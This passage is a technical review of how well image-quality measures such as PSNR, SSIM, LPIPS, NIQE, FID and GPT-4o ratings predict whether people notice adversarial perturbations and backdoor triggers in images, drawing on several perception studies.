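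PSNR also isn't an independent check in this case, because the program that creates IU's triggers uses the PSNR limit as one of its goals. The paper includes enlarged versions of its figures in case the triggers look invisible only because the figures are small. It then states that human observers still can't perceive the triggers, but it doesn't report a test.

*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* uses LPIPS and SSIM. It treats an LPIPS above 0.5 as generally perceptible, citing an earlier paper on a variant of LPIPS. Univ's trigger, at 0.297, would count as imperceptible by that standard, unless the two papers used different networks. The white square in the corner, at 0.018 on CIFAR-10, would also count as imperceptible, although people noticed about nine in ten local patches in the experiment with three kinds of observer.

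The paper doesn't apply the limit consistently. It calls the triggers of the Input-Aware attack perceptible because of their high LPIPS and very low SSIM, but their LPIPS on CIFAR-10 is only 0.236. The paper's own alternative triggers, which it calls "consistently stealthy", have an SSIM of only about 0.16 to 0.27, far below Univ's 0.824.

Those SSIM values are hard to reconcile with the stated budgets. For a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports an average SSIM of about 0.25. With the standard constants, a change of at most 8 steps can't lower a window's SSIM much below 0.29, the value for the reversed edge, unless the window is nearly black. LPIPS also stays at about 0.127 for most of the attacks when the budget rises from 8/255 to 32/255. Either the program used different constants and the attacks left most of the larger budget unused, or the pictures differed in something besides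 the perturbation, such as the scaling of their colour values.

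## Do those measures predict what people notice?

Full-reference measures predict fairly well how noticeable noise is to people who can see the original. Their predictions are less accurate when alterations differ in shape, and even less accurate when viewers can't see the original.

### Noise at different strengths

*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues, 2019) compared 18 measures with people's ratings of noise. The researchers applied six attacks to 12 ImageNet photographs at five strengths each, producing 360 altered pictures. In a laboratory, 18 people saw every altered picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

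| Measure | Rank correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| MAD | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.958 |
| L2 | 0.958 |
| SSIM | 0.939 |
| L0 | 0.915 |
| L∞ | 0.645 |

MAD, which allows for contrast sensitivity and masking, came closest to people's ranking, but the much simpler PSNR was nearly as good.

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable for judging how visible these changes are. Their results support this for L∞ but not for L2, which did as well as PSNR and better than SSIM. L2 and PSNR were bound to tie because all the pictures were the same size, so a larger L2 always meant a lower PSNR.

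L∞ may have done badly because some of the attacks don't limit the largest change. The C&W attack, for example, keeps the total change small but can alter a few values a lot. Liu and colleagues measured a PSNR of 44.3 dB for C&W, the best of any attack they measured, and 30.4 dB for FGSM, a simple noise attack. Yet C&W's largest change was slightly greater than FGSM's.

The correlations are high in large part because Fezza and colleagues chose strengths ranging from imperceptible to very annoying, and almost any sensible measure can distinguish faint noise from heavy noise. After they fitted a curve to the scores, PSNR had a linear correlation of 0.962 with the ratings. If PSNR's predicted ratings had varied only a quarter as much, with errors of the same size, the correlation would have been about 0.66.

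A claim that an alteration is covert concerns only the faint end of the scale, where "imperceptible" and "perceptible, but not annoying" are one point apart. PSNR's typical error was 0.36 points, so it would often put a picture on the wrong side of a cutoff between the two.

### Changes of different shapes

If a measure captures what people notice, it should have about the same value whenever a change becomes just noticeable. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested this for several measures, including the whole family of p-norms:

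p-norm = (Σ |dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

L2 is the Lp norm with p = 2, and L∞ is the limit as p grows. A larger p gives more weight to the biggest changes. Sen and colleagues found 27 attack papers, each cited more than 100 times, that used Lp norms. A fifth of these papers assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, and half used them because earlier papers had.

Sixty-eight workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Each press of an arrow key made an alteration one step stronger, and participants stopped when the picture looked just noticeably different from the original. They could also go back to the original. In four extra trials, the picture suddenly became very noisy at step 20. The researchers kept only the 42 people who stopped close to that point all four times.

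Two of the ten alterations were adversarial noise. For the other eight, Sen and colleagues chose some of the colour values and moved them all towards the middle of the range by the same number of steps. If k values each change by a steps, the p-norm is a × k^(1/p). So if two of these alterations change the same number of values, their norms are equal only when a is the same, whatever p is. If people notice one at a smaller a than the other, no p-norm can correctly predict when they will notice both.

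The table gives the median number of steps for eight cases. The last two columns are calculated from those medians.

| Photograph | What changed | Steps when just noticed | PSNR | 3-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 288 scattered red values | 57.5 | 42.6 dB | 380 |
| Panda | All three colours of 96 scattered pixels | 31 | 48.0 dB | 205 |
| Panda | A square of 101 by 101 pixels | 6 | 42.0 dB | 188 |
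| Panda | The whole picture | 9.5 | 28.6 dB | 613 |
| Cat | 288 scattered red values | 62 | 42.0 dB | 409 |
| Cat | 288 red values around the eyes | 37 | 46.5 dB | 244 |
| Cat | A rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels | 35 | 46.9 dB | 231 |
| Cat | A square of 101 by 101 pixels | 12 | 36.0 dB | 375 |

In the cat image, people noticed changes to 288 red values at 37 steps when the values were around the eyes, but only at 62 steps when they were scattered, a difference that no p-norm can account for.

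Norms also imply that a change is more noticeable when it covers more of the picture. In the panda picture, however, people noticed the change at 6 steps when it covered only a square, but not until 9.5 when it covered the whole picture. Sen and colleagues suggest that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur. Without an edge, the change only lowers the contrast slightly.

PSNR did no better than the norms. Its values at the point of noticing span 19 dB, so the largest typical change was about nine times the smallest. In seven of the eight cases, people noticed the alteration while PSNR was still well above 30 dB.

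SSIM also had no constant value, and neither did a distance based on the last hidden layer of Inception V3, an image classifier. For the macaw image, the median distance was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for noise from the PGD attack. The researchers made that noise to mislead the same classifier, so it is unsurprising that the classifier's responses changed a lot before people noticed anything. LPIPS combines several layers of a network, so this result doesn't apply to it directly.

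The norm with p = 3 came closest to a constant, varying by a factor of 3.3 in the table, compared with about 9 for L2 and 10 for L∞. That is still too much variation for a useful cut-off, because a limit strict enough to exclude the visible square on the panda would also exclude whole-picture changes less than a third as strong as the ones people noticed. A different selection of shapes might also favour another value of p.

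### Why the two results are compatible

Fezza and colleagues used similar kinds of noise at very different strengths. Sen and colleagues compared very different kinds of change, each at the strength where people began to notice it. So a measure can do well in the first test and badly in the second.

People looking at the macaw image could just notice PGD noise at a PSNR of 42.0 dB and lowered contrast at 29.5 dB. If we test only noise or only contrast, a lower PSNR goes with a more noticeable change, so either test could find a nearly perfect correlation. But most people would notice noise at 38 dB and miss lowered contrast at 32 dB, even though the contrast change is larger by PSNR.

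PSNR is therefore a reasonable way to compare two strengths of the same attack, but using it to claim that a warp is less visible than a noise pattern is much riskier.

### Averages over many pictures

LPIPS did well in a test that mixed several kinds of change. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) used seven attacks at three strengths each, including noise, slight warps, recolouring and distortions like those from JPEG compression. People on Mechanical Turk saw an original and its altered version for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second gap, and said whether the two were the same. They gave about 14,000 answers and judged 4.1 per cent of identical pairs to be different.

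For each attack and strength, the researchers compared the share of "different" answers with the average LPIPS value. The correlation was 0.94 when LPIPS used the AlexNet network, the best result of any measure they compared, including L2 and SSIM. Because the changes differed in kind as well as in strength, this is stronger evidence for LPIPS than the laboratory ratings of noise are for PSNR. However, the test didn't include patches.

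The correlation is also between averages, each taken over about 130 pictures, for 21 combinations of attack and strength. Averaging cancels most of the errors that a measure makes on single pictures. If LPIPS had a correlation of only 0.5 with how noticeable the alterations are in single pictures, and its errors were unrelated from one picture to the next, the averages could still correlate at 0.99. The result is good evidence that LPIPS can rank attacks of these kinds by how noticeable they are to people who see the original, but it doesn't show that LPIPS can predict how noticeable an alteration is in a particular picture.

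Laidlaw and colleagues used a simplified version of LPIPS that omits the weights fitted to human judgements and takes a square root at the end, so their values can't be compared with those from the usual program.

### Rotations, shifts and coloured light

*Invariance of deep image quality metrics to affine transformations* (Alabau-Bosque, Daudén-Oliver and colleagues, 2024) compares human thresholds with those of six measures. People saw an original and an altered version and had to pick the altered one. They were right 75 per cent of the time when the picture was rotated by 3.6 degrees, shifted by 0.23 degrees of the visual field, or enlarged by 3 per cent. The researchers also measured how far the colour of the light in a scene could change before people noticed.

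A measure has no threshold of its own, because any change to a picture gives a different score from that of two identical pictures. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues therefore worked out a threshold in three steps.

1. They took a public collection of distorted pictures that people had already rated, and used the ratings to convert every measure's scores to a common scale from 0 to 1.
2. They tested five observers on pictures from this collection. The observers began to tell distorted pictures from originals at 0.44 on the scale.
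3. They calculated how much rotation, shift, enlargement or colour change brought each measure's average score up to 0.44.

For ImageNet pictures, a rotation of 0.1 to 0.2 degrees was enough to count as noticeable under all six measures, which included SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS. People needed 16 to 33 times as much rotation to notice it. An enlargement of less than 1 per cent also counted as noticeable under every measure. For sideways shifts, the thresholds for DISTS and PIM, a measure trained on neighbouring video frames, were close to people's, but with wide margins of error. The results also varied between image collections, and no measure matched people on every kind of change.

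The measures' sensitivities to different alterations weren't even in the same order as people's. For a given amount of pixel error in ImageNet pictures, people were most sensitive to enlargement and least sensitive to a yellow-blue shift in the light, while LPIPS was the reverse. If the same holds for colour filters, LPIPS would exaggerate how noticeable they are, even to someone who has the original.

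Alabau-Bosque and colleagues also express the human threshold in each measure's own units. For LPIPS with the VGG network, it is 0.017. This threshold comes from a test with people, unlike the cut-offs of 0.29 and 0.5 in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. It is also far stricter, although values from different networks aren't directly comparable. But it doesn't carry over to other kinds of change. A rotation of about 0.15 degrees, which is much too small for people to notice, brings LPIPS to the same level.

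### When the original is missing

In all these experiments, people could see the original. Liu and colleagues also calculated how well 24 measures ranked their 23 attack versions by how often observers detected them without seeing the original. The table gives rank correlations between some of those measures and the detection rates. The correlations for PSNR and SSIM are negative because a higher score means a closer match to the original. SAM treats a pixel's colour values as a direction and measures the angle between the original pixel's direction and the altered pixel's.

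| Measure | All attacks, with the original | All attacks, with samples | All attacks, with nothing | Noise only, with samples | Noise only, with nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| PSNR | −0.82 | −0.59 | −0.48 | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| L2 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| LPIPS | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| SSIM | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.50 | −0.77 | −0.70 |
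| L∞ | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Squaring a rank correlation gives the share of the variation in one ranking that the other accounts for. For PSNR, that share falls from 67 per cent when people have the original to 23 per cent when they have nothing to compare with. For LPIPS, it falls less, from 61 to 35 per cent.

These correlations are uncertain because they are based on only 23 attack versions. The 95 per cent interval is about 0.6 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.82, and about 0.1 to 0.75 for one of 0.48. The other measures decline too, but this adds little evidence because they all rely on the same detection rates and many of them rank the attacks similarly.

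Inconsistent answers are unlikely to explain the decline, because the detection rates from the two tests without the original had a rank correlation of 0.97. People who did not see the original largely agreed on which attacks were more noticeable, but the measures did not reproduce that ranking.

Two of the attacks show how this happens.

| | TrojanNN square | Instagram filter |
|---|---|---|
| PSNR | 19.0 dB | 12.6 dB |
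| SSIM | 0.874 | 0.722 |
| LPIPS | 0.072 | 0.083 |
| Detected with the original | 98.9% | 98.6% |
| Detected without the original | About 99% | 33–39% |

By all three measures, the filter is a larger change than the square, but it is the one people mostly miss when they can't see the original. No cut-off on any of these scores would therefore class the filter as hidden and the square as visible.

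For noise alone, the correlations for most of the measures in the table stay above 0.7 even without samples. Liu and colleagues conclude that some of these measures could replace human testing for this kind of attack. That seems reasonable for ranking attacks, although only 12 of the attacks were noise, and a measure can rank attacks well without showing where noise stops being visible. L∞ is useless here, probably because many of the noise attacks had the same budget of 8/255. For patches and global transformations, the correlations were weak.

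### Distance from the original and what looks normal

Suppose an inspector sees only a photograph of a kitchen with yellow walls. Its PSNR might be 15 dB if someone made it by recolouring white walls, but would be about 60 dB if they changed a single pixel in a photograph of the same kitchen with yellow walls. The finished picture is identical in both cases, so the inspector has no basis for reacting differently.

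A full-reference score can therefore predict this inspector's verdict only if larger changes also tend to make pictures look stranger. Adding noise usually has this effect, because most photographs are fairly clean. Colour filters often don't, because they make pictures look more like other ordinary photographs, such as those taken at sunset or with an older camera.

Some changes make a picture look less suspicious even as they increase its distance from the original. For example, smoothing away the grain in a poor photograph increases every measure of that distance, but an inspector may find the result more natural.

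In Blau and Michaeli's terms, these scores measure distortion, while an inspector without the original judges something closer to realism.

### Single pictures in SCOOTER

Fazlija and colleagues tested how well 15 full-reference measures predicted the ratings of individual pictures, which participants gave without the originals for comparison. For each of six attacks, they correlated the pictures' average ratings with each measure's scores. A positive correlation always meant that the measure agreed with people. The number of ratings per picture is calculated from the size of each study.

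| Attack | Altered pictures rated | Ratings per picture | Best measure | TOPIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | 422 | 8.8 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | 0.459 |
| DiffAttack | 1,125 | 2.2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | 0.267 |
| cAdv | 893 | 3.4 | PieAPP, 0.169 | −0.057 |
| NCF | 1,839 | 1.7 | PSNR, 0.149 | 0.127 |
| ACA | 1,099 | 2.3 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | 0.135 |
| AdvPP | 241 | 10.4 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | 0.097 |

TOPIQ, the network trained on human quality ratings, was the best measure for four of the six attacks, but its correlation exceeded 0.3 for only one of them. PieAPP, another network trained on human judgements, was best for cAdv's recoloured pictures, where TOPIQ did not help.

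Some of these correlations may be low because the ratings are unreliable. With only two ratings per picture, the average depends heavily on who rated it. NCF's pictures also had an average rating of −1.69 on a scale that ends at −2, which leaves little variation to predict.

Neither problem explains the result for AdvPP, which had about ten ratings per picture and an average rating of −0.52, well away from the end of the scale. Its best correlation, with TOPIQ, was still the lowest of all. With 241 pictures, the 95 per cent interval for that correlation runs from about −0.03 to 0.22, so TOPIQ predicted the ratings weakly at best.

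These figures aren't directly comparable with the correlations of 0.45 to 0.59 for observers who weren't shown the original. Liu and colleagues ranked whole attacks, which differ widely, while Fazlija and colleagues ranked pictures made by the same attack. We would expect an equally good measure to produce lower correlations in the second case.

TOPIQ's average score for each attack was also a poor guide to how noticeable the attack was. ACA had the worst average of the six, but people's ratings of its pictures were closer to their ratings of untouched pictures than those for any other attack except AdvPP. ACA in effect redraws the picture, and the result only vaguely resembles the original. That lowers a score based on comparison, but matters less to someone who has never seen the original. NCF was the easiest attack to notice and AdvPP the hardest, yet their average scores were nearly the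 same, at 0.346 and 0.359.

### When a score changes and the picture looks the same

A tiny change to a picture can also greatly shift its score. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) used 12,227 sets of three pictures, each with an original and two distorted versions. All five judges of each set had agreed on which version was closer to the original. Ghildyal and Liu then altered that version slightly and checked whether a measure would now rank the other as closer.

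The last two columns below cover only the sets in which the measure had agreed with people at first.

| Measure | Agreed with people at first | Ranking reversed by faint noise | Ranking reversed by one altered pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |

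LPIPS with AlexNet agreed with people most often, but was also one of the easiest to mislead. A measure that agrees with people on ordinary distortions may therefore still be unreliable when someone designs a change to affect it. DISTS agreed with people almost as often and withstood the noise much better, though not the single pixel.

The noise changed no colour value by more than about 4 steps out of 255, half the usual limit. Ghildyal and Liu judged it imperceptible from the size of the changes and their own inspection, without testing other people. Their judgement is plausible, because the noise that caused errors in LPIPS with AlexNet had an average PSNR of 46.8 dB, while participants in Sen and colleagues' study did not notice PGD noise on the macaw until PSNR fell to 42.0 dB. A single altered pixel may be easier to see, since that attack limits how many pixels change but not by how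 much.

Ghildyal and Liu made scores worse while the pictures looked the same. Someone designing an attack would want a better score, and could get one without making the alteration any harder to see. Ghildyal and Liu didn't test this, but their experiment shows that a score can change when the appearance doesn't. If an attack uses a score as one of its goals, as *IU* does with PSNR, a good value of that score is weak evidence of covertness.

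A measure can still predict what people notice when alterations are tuned to it. In the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, two of the seven attacks used a distance like LPIPS as their limit, and the correlation with people's answers across all seven was still 0.94.

A measure that was not used to design an attack is a better check on it, but not a fully independent one. Ghildyal and Liu selected 2,726 pictures in which slight pixel shifts had reversed the ranking by LPIPS with AlexNet. The same shifts reversed the ranking by SSIM in 4 per cent of the cases where it had agreed with people, compared with 6 per cent for LPIPS with VGG and 31 per cent for one version of PIM. When the researchers added faint noise, also designed against LPIPS with AlexNet, the figure for LPIPS with VGG rose to as much as 43 per cent.

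## Can visibility be scored without the original?

Scores that compare a picture with its original can't be used without the original. Researchers have tried three automatic substitutes. No-reference measures score one picture by itself. Distribution measures compare a set of altered pictures with a set of natural ones. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can rate how altered a picture looks. In SCOOTER, a vision-language model ranked the attacks much as people did, while the main distribution measure almost reversed the human ranking.

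### How NIQE scores a single picture

NIQE (natural image quality evaluator) measures how far a picture's pixel statistics are from those of good photographs. It uses statistics from BRISQUE, an earlier measure that Mittal, Moorthy and Bovik (2012) introduced in *No-Reference Image Quality Assessment in the Spatial Domain*. A program computes NIQE in four steps.

1. It converts the picture to brightness values and normalises each pixel, using a small window around it:

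   normalised value = (pixel − local mean) ÷ (local standard deviation + 1)

2. It cuts the picture into patches of 96 by 96 pixels and describes each patch with 36 numbers. These record the shape and spread of the normalised values, and of the products of neighbouring values in four directions, at two picture sizes.
3. It fits a multivariate Gaussian, a bell curve in 36 dimensions, to the picture's patches. This gives the average ν of each number and a table Σ of how the numbers vary together.
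4. It compares this Gaussian with one that the developers fitted to sharp patches from 125 undistorted photographs:

   NIQE = √[(ν₁ − ν₂)ᵀ ((Σ₁ + Σ₂) ÷ 2)⁻¹ (ν₁ − ν₂)]

If each patch had only one number, NIQE would be the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread. For example, if good patches averaged 2.0, the picture's patches averaged 2.6 and both had a standard deviation of 0.3, NIQE would be 2. Lower scores are better.

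The method works because normalised values in natural photographs roughly follow a bell curve, and common flaws change the curve's shape. Mittal and colleagues show that blur gives the curve a sharper peak and noise thins its tails. A few hand calculations show which alterations affect the normalised values.

| Pixel | Change | Normalised value before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps above the local mean, local deviation 10 | Whole picture brightened by 65 steps | 0.91 | 0.91 |
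| The same pixel | Contrast doubled | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| At the mean of a plain area, local deviation 0 | Raised 8 steps by noise of ±8 | 0 | 0.89 |
| At the mean of a busy area, local deviation 40 | Raised 8 steps by noise of ±8 | 0 | 0.19 |

Noise changes the values much more in a plain area, where people also notice it more easily, than in a busy one. Brightening has no effect unless it pushes pixels past the maximum of 255. A 4-by-4-pixel alteration should also have little effect, because it covers only 16 of the 9,216 pixels in a 96-by-96 patch.

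NIQE is also awkward to use on small pictures. A 224-by-224 picture contains only four whole patches, too few to reliably estimate how 36 numbers vary together. A CIFAR-10 picture is smaller than one patch, so researchers have to enlarge it or refit the model with smaller patches.

*A Feature-Enriched Completely Blind Image Quality Evaluator* (Zhang, Zhang and Bovik, 2015) presents IL-NIQE, a later version of NIQE that adds colour and other statistics. IL-NIQE calculates a distance for each patch and averages the distances. The separate distances could help locate an odd region, but the average can hide it.

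### BRISQUE and CLIP-IQA

BRISQUE uses the same kind of statistics as NIQE, but it is trained on pictures that people have rated to predict quality from those statistics, rather than measuring a distance from good photographs. Mittal and colleagues found that BRISQUE predicted quality ratings better than PSNR and SSIM, even though those measures use the original. They also argue that full-reference measures don't assess quality in the strict sense, because they measure fidelity to another picture that may itself have flaws.

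CLIP-IQA relies on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, explain that it gives CLIP the picture together with contrasting text prompts. In the basic version, these are "Good photo" and "Bad photo". CLIP produces a similarity s for each prompt, and the score is

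CLIP-IQA = e^(s for good) ÷ (e^(s for good) + e^(s for bad))

The score is 0.5 when the two similarities are equal and 0.73 when the similarity to "good" is higher by 1. Because the prompts describe quality, a skilfully altered picture can score high and a dull, unaltered one can score low.

### Why a poor score is not a verdict of tampering

NIQE and BRISQUE agree well with quality ratings for flaws such as noise, blur and compression. *Completely Blind Algorithms*, a list of such measures, gives a rank correlation of 0.91 for NIQE. But an inspector who suspects tampering has to decide where a flaw came from. A hand-held photograph taken at dusk may score badly because it is blurred and grainy, yet the inspector can explain both flaws without assuming an attack.

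The opposite error occurs with colour. NIQE and BRISQUE use only brightness, so turning someone's skin green without changing its brightness leaves both scores the same, even though most people would notice at once. A sharp photograph with a plausible new wall colour would also keep its good score, but many people would miss that change too.

A no-reference score has no built-in baseline. SSIM is 1 when nothing has changed, but an untouched photograph can have almost any NIQE score. To find out whether NIQE detects an attack, researchers need its scores for both untouched and altered pictures. If untouched pictures averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and altered ones averaged 6 with the same spread, NIQE would separate them with a d′ of only 0.5.

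The released NIQE program lets users fit the model to their own photographs, so an auditor who has unaltered, heavily compressed pictures from the collection under inspection could fit it to those. The score would then measure how unusual a picture is for that collection, which is closer to what a knowledgeable observer judges. It would still miss changes that don't affect the 36 numbers.

### FID compares two sets of pictures

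The best-known distribution measure is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). A program runs every picture through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and keeps 2,048 numbers from a late layer. For each set of pictures, it calculates the average μ of these numbers and a table Σ of their variances and covariances. Then

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a table. If each picture had only one number, the formula would be

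(difference in averages)² + (difference in standard deviations)²

Suppose the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) describes each picture by a single number, which has a standard deviation of 2 among natural pictures and rises by 10 when a picture is altered. If every picture in a set is altered, the FID between that set and the natural one is 100. If only 1 per cent are altered, it is about 0.06, although each altered picture is as unusual as before. FID is therefore a poor way to detect a few poisoned pictures in a training set.

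It doesn't work for one picture either. A single picture has no spread, so the formula compares a standard deviation of 0 with the set's 2. On average, a randomly chosen untouched picture would be a distance of 8 from its own set, half from the missing spread and half from the picture's difference from the set's average.

Small sets have the same problem to a lesser degree. The table for 2,048 numbers has about 2.1 million different entries, and a few hundred pictures are too few to estimate them accurately. The errors usually make the distance larger, so a smaller set can look less natural just because it is smaller.

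A low FID doesn't guarantee that people will miss the alteration, because two sets of images can have the same feature averages and covariances and still look different. The total variation distance, by contrast, limits how well any observer can tell the two sets apart.

### Generated pictures that fooled people but scored worse

In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) tested FID and other measures against people's judgements of generated pictures. They collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 paid participants about pictures from 41 image generators. Each participant saw one picture at a time and said whether it was real or fake. The more often participants misjudged a generator's pictures, the more realistic the researchers considered those pictures.

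None of the 17 measures studied, in its usual form, closely matched people's judgments. Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, were the most convincing for three of the four image collections, but the measure FID often ranked them below GANs, an older type of generator. For faces, diffusion models and GANs fooled people about equally often.

Stein and colleagues traced part of the disagreement to Inception-V3. They mapped which parts of a picture affected FID. In portraits, the important areas were usually outside the face, and in bedroom scenes, a single object mattered most. An altered eye, which people would probably notice, might therefore hardly change FID.

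Replacing Inception-V3 with DINOv2, a network trained on images without category labels, made the Fréchet distance agree with people's judgements. This is good evidence that the choice of network matters when comparing large sets of generated pictures, but it doesn't show that the same change works for a few hundred altered photographs.

### SCOOTER's ranking puts the most obvious attack first

Fazlija and colleagues used DINOv2 to compare the six attacks in their main SCOOTER studies, but the Fréchet distance still ranked them in almost the opposite order from people. A smaller gap in people's ratings again means the attack was harder to notice. The numbers of pictures are calculated from the attacks' success rates.

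| Attack | Altered pictures | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | Combined points (higher is better) | Gap in people's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 17 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 11 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 21 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 21 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 19 | 2.59 |
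| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 31 | 2.72 |

The rank correlation between the Fréchet distance and the gap in people's ratings is −0.94, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sample size may explain much of this correlation, because NCF has the most pictures and the lowest distance, while AdvPP has the fewest pictures and the highest distance. Recalculating the distance with 240 pictures from every attack would show how much of the difference between attacks remains.

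Results for the kernel distance give this explanation some support. The kernel distance compares how similar pictures are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets, and its usual estimate doesn't grow systematically when the sets are small. Its ranking isn't reversed, but the rank correlation is 0.2 across only six attacks, so the ranking isn't useful.

The combined points come from eight measures, including one full-reference measure, TOPIQ. For each measure, the best attack gets 5 points and the worst gets 0. NCF came first by a wide margin, although people found it the most obvious attack.

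Precision, another of the eight, shows why distribution measures can miss an obvious alteration. It is the share of altered pictures that are at least as close to some real picture, in DINOv2's features, as that real picture's fifth-nearest neighbour is. An altered photograph can meet this condition just by staying near its own original. For each of the six attacks, at least 95.8 per cent of the altered pictures met it, even though people usually saw that they were altered.

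### GPT-4o as a judge

Fazlija and colleagues also gave the pictures to GPT-4o, one at a time. They adapted the human participants' instructions and asked only for a rating on the same scale, from −2 to +2. GPT-4o rated 95.8 per cent of the real pictures as real, so it wrongly flagged at most 4.2 per cent of them. The table uses this upper limit to calculate d′.

| Attack | Altered pictures flagged | d′ | GPT-4o's rating gap | People's rating gap |
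|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 29.5% | 1.2 | 1.31 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 61.4% | 2.0 | 2.44 | 1.87 |
| SemanticAdv | 89.1% | 3.0 | 2.71 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 88.7% | 2.9 | 3.32 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 90.2% | 3.0 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 94.7% | 3.3 | 3.31 | 2.72 |

GPT-4o flagged only 29.5 per cent of AdvPP's pictures, but it was fairly good at telling them from real ones (d′ = 1.2). The flagging rate was low because GPT-4o had a high threshold for flagging a picture.

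The two sets of gaps have a rank correlation of 0.83, far better than that of the Fréchet distance. The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare, because GPT-4o gave real pictures an average of 1.81, close to the top of the scale, while people were less certain. Six attacks are also too few to show how well the agreement would hold for others.

Fazlija and colleagues recommend GPT-4o only as a preliminary screen. Rating a full set of 2,966 altered pictures with the model would cost about $4.90, compared with about £215 ($293) for a study with people. A researcher could use the model to reject conspicuous attacks, then pay participants to judge the rest.

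The result may depend on the task. In the Silent Branding test, GPT-4o rejected original pictures nearly as often as altered ones when shown them one at a time. SCOOTER's instructions listed common signs of editing, which may have made the task easier. GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of the original ImageNet pictures, since they have long been public.

A newer, more capable model should be a better detector than GPT-4o, but it could be a worse stand-in for people if it finds traces that they can't see. To validate a model as a substitute for human observers, researchers need to check that it makes similar judgements to the observers, including similar mistakes, as well as checking its accuracy.

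Some attacks, such as M-Attack-V2, target vision-language models, so their noise might also distort such a model's rating of whether a picture is altered.

### Raising a quality score without improving the picture

No altered picture can match its original better than an exact copy does. But the original doesn't have the best possible score on a no-reference measure, so an altered version can score higher.

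In *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022) created one fixed pattern for each of seven quality measures, designed to raise that measure's score for any picture. They tested the pattern for PaQ-2-PiQ, a network trained on people's quality ratings, on 200 new pictures. The amplitudes below are converted to the usual scale of 0 to 255.

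| Approximate amplitude of the pattern | Average rise in PaQ-2-PiQ |
|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4.2 points |
| 10 steps | 17.1 points |
| 26 steps | 42.3 points |
| 51 steps | 60.9 points |

PaQ-2-PiQ's scale runs from 0 to 100, so these are large increases. Raising the pattern's amplitude made it easier to see and made the picture worse, but the score kept improving. A good score therefore doesn't guarantee that a picture looks clean.

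The researchers then tested all seven measures on compressed video. Four were vulnerable, and three (KonCept512, NIMA and SPAQ) were stable. Close agreement with human ratings didn't guarantee stability. In one benchmark, the vulnerable MDTVSFA had the highest correlation with those ratings, at 0.94, and the stable NIMA had the lowest, at 0.85. The test used only one type of perturbation, so the three stable measures might fail against another.

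Antsiferova and colleagues extended the comparison to 15 no-reference measures, including CLIP-IQA, and nine attacks, and found that some measures were highly resistant. They also note that people have practical reasons to inflate these scores, such as winning a competition between image-processing programs or moving a picture up in search results.

If researchers choose an attack's settings because they produce a good NIQE score, that score is no longer an independent check, for the same reason that PSNR isn't. This is true even though an attacker who wants a picture to look normal may never target NIQE or PaQ-2-PiQ.

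### Nine scores at once

One response to unreliable scores is to report several. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses nine, because no single score is perfect and scores can conflict. Six compare the altered picture with its original: PSNR, LPIPS, DISTS, TOPIQ, MS-SSIM (SSIM computed at several picture sizes) and LF (the average change in coarse detail). NIQE and CLIP-IQA need only the altered picture, and FID compares sets of pictures.

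The scores disagree sharply about the seven existing attacks in the study, all run with a budget of 16/255 on the same 1,000 pictures.

| Attack | Average success against classifiers | FID (lower is better) | NIQE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 40.9 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 59.9 | 13.08 |
| MDCSMI | 46.7% | 73.3 | 23.74 |
| DIM | 57.1% | 76.4 | 10.34 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 97.5 | 7.88 |
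| MDCSMEF | 81.2% | 112.3 | 7.08 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 143.2 | 6.75 |

OPS is the best attack by NIQE and the worst by FID, and the two metrics' rankings of all seven attacks have a correlation of −0.75. Without human judgements, we can't tell which ranking is closer to what people notice. The paper gives no NIQE score for the untouched pictures, so even a score of 6.75 is hard to interpret.

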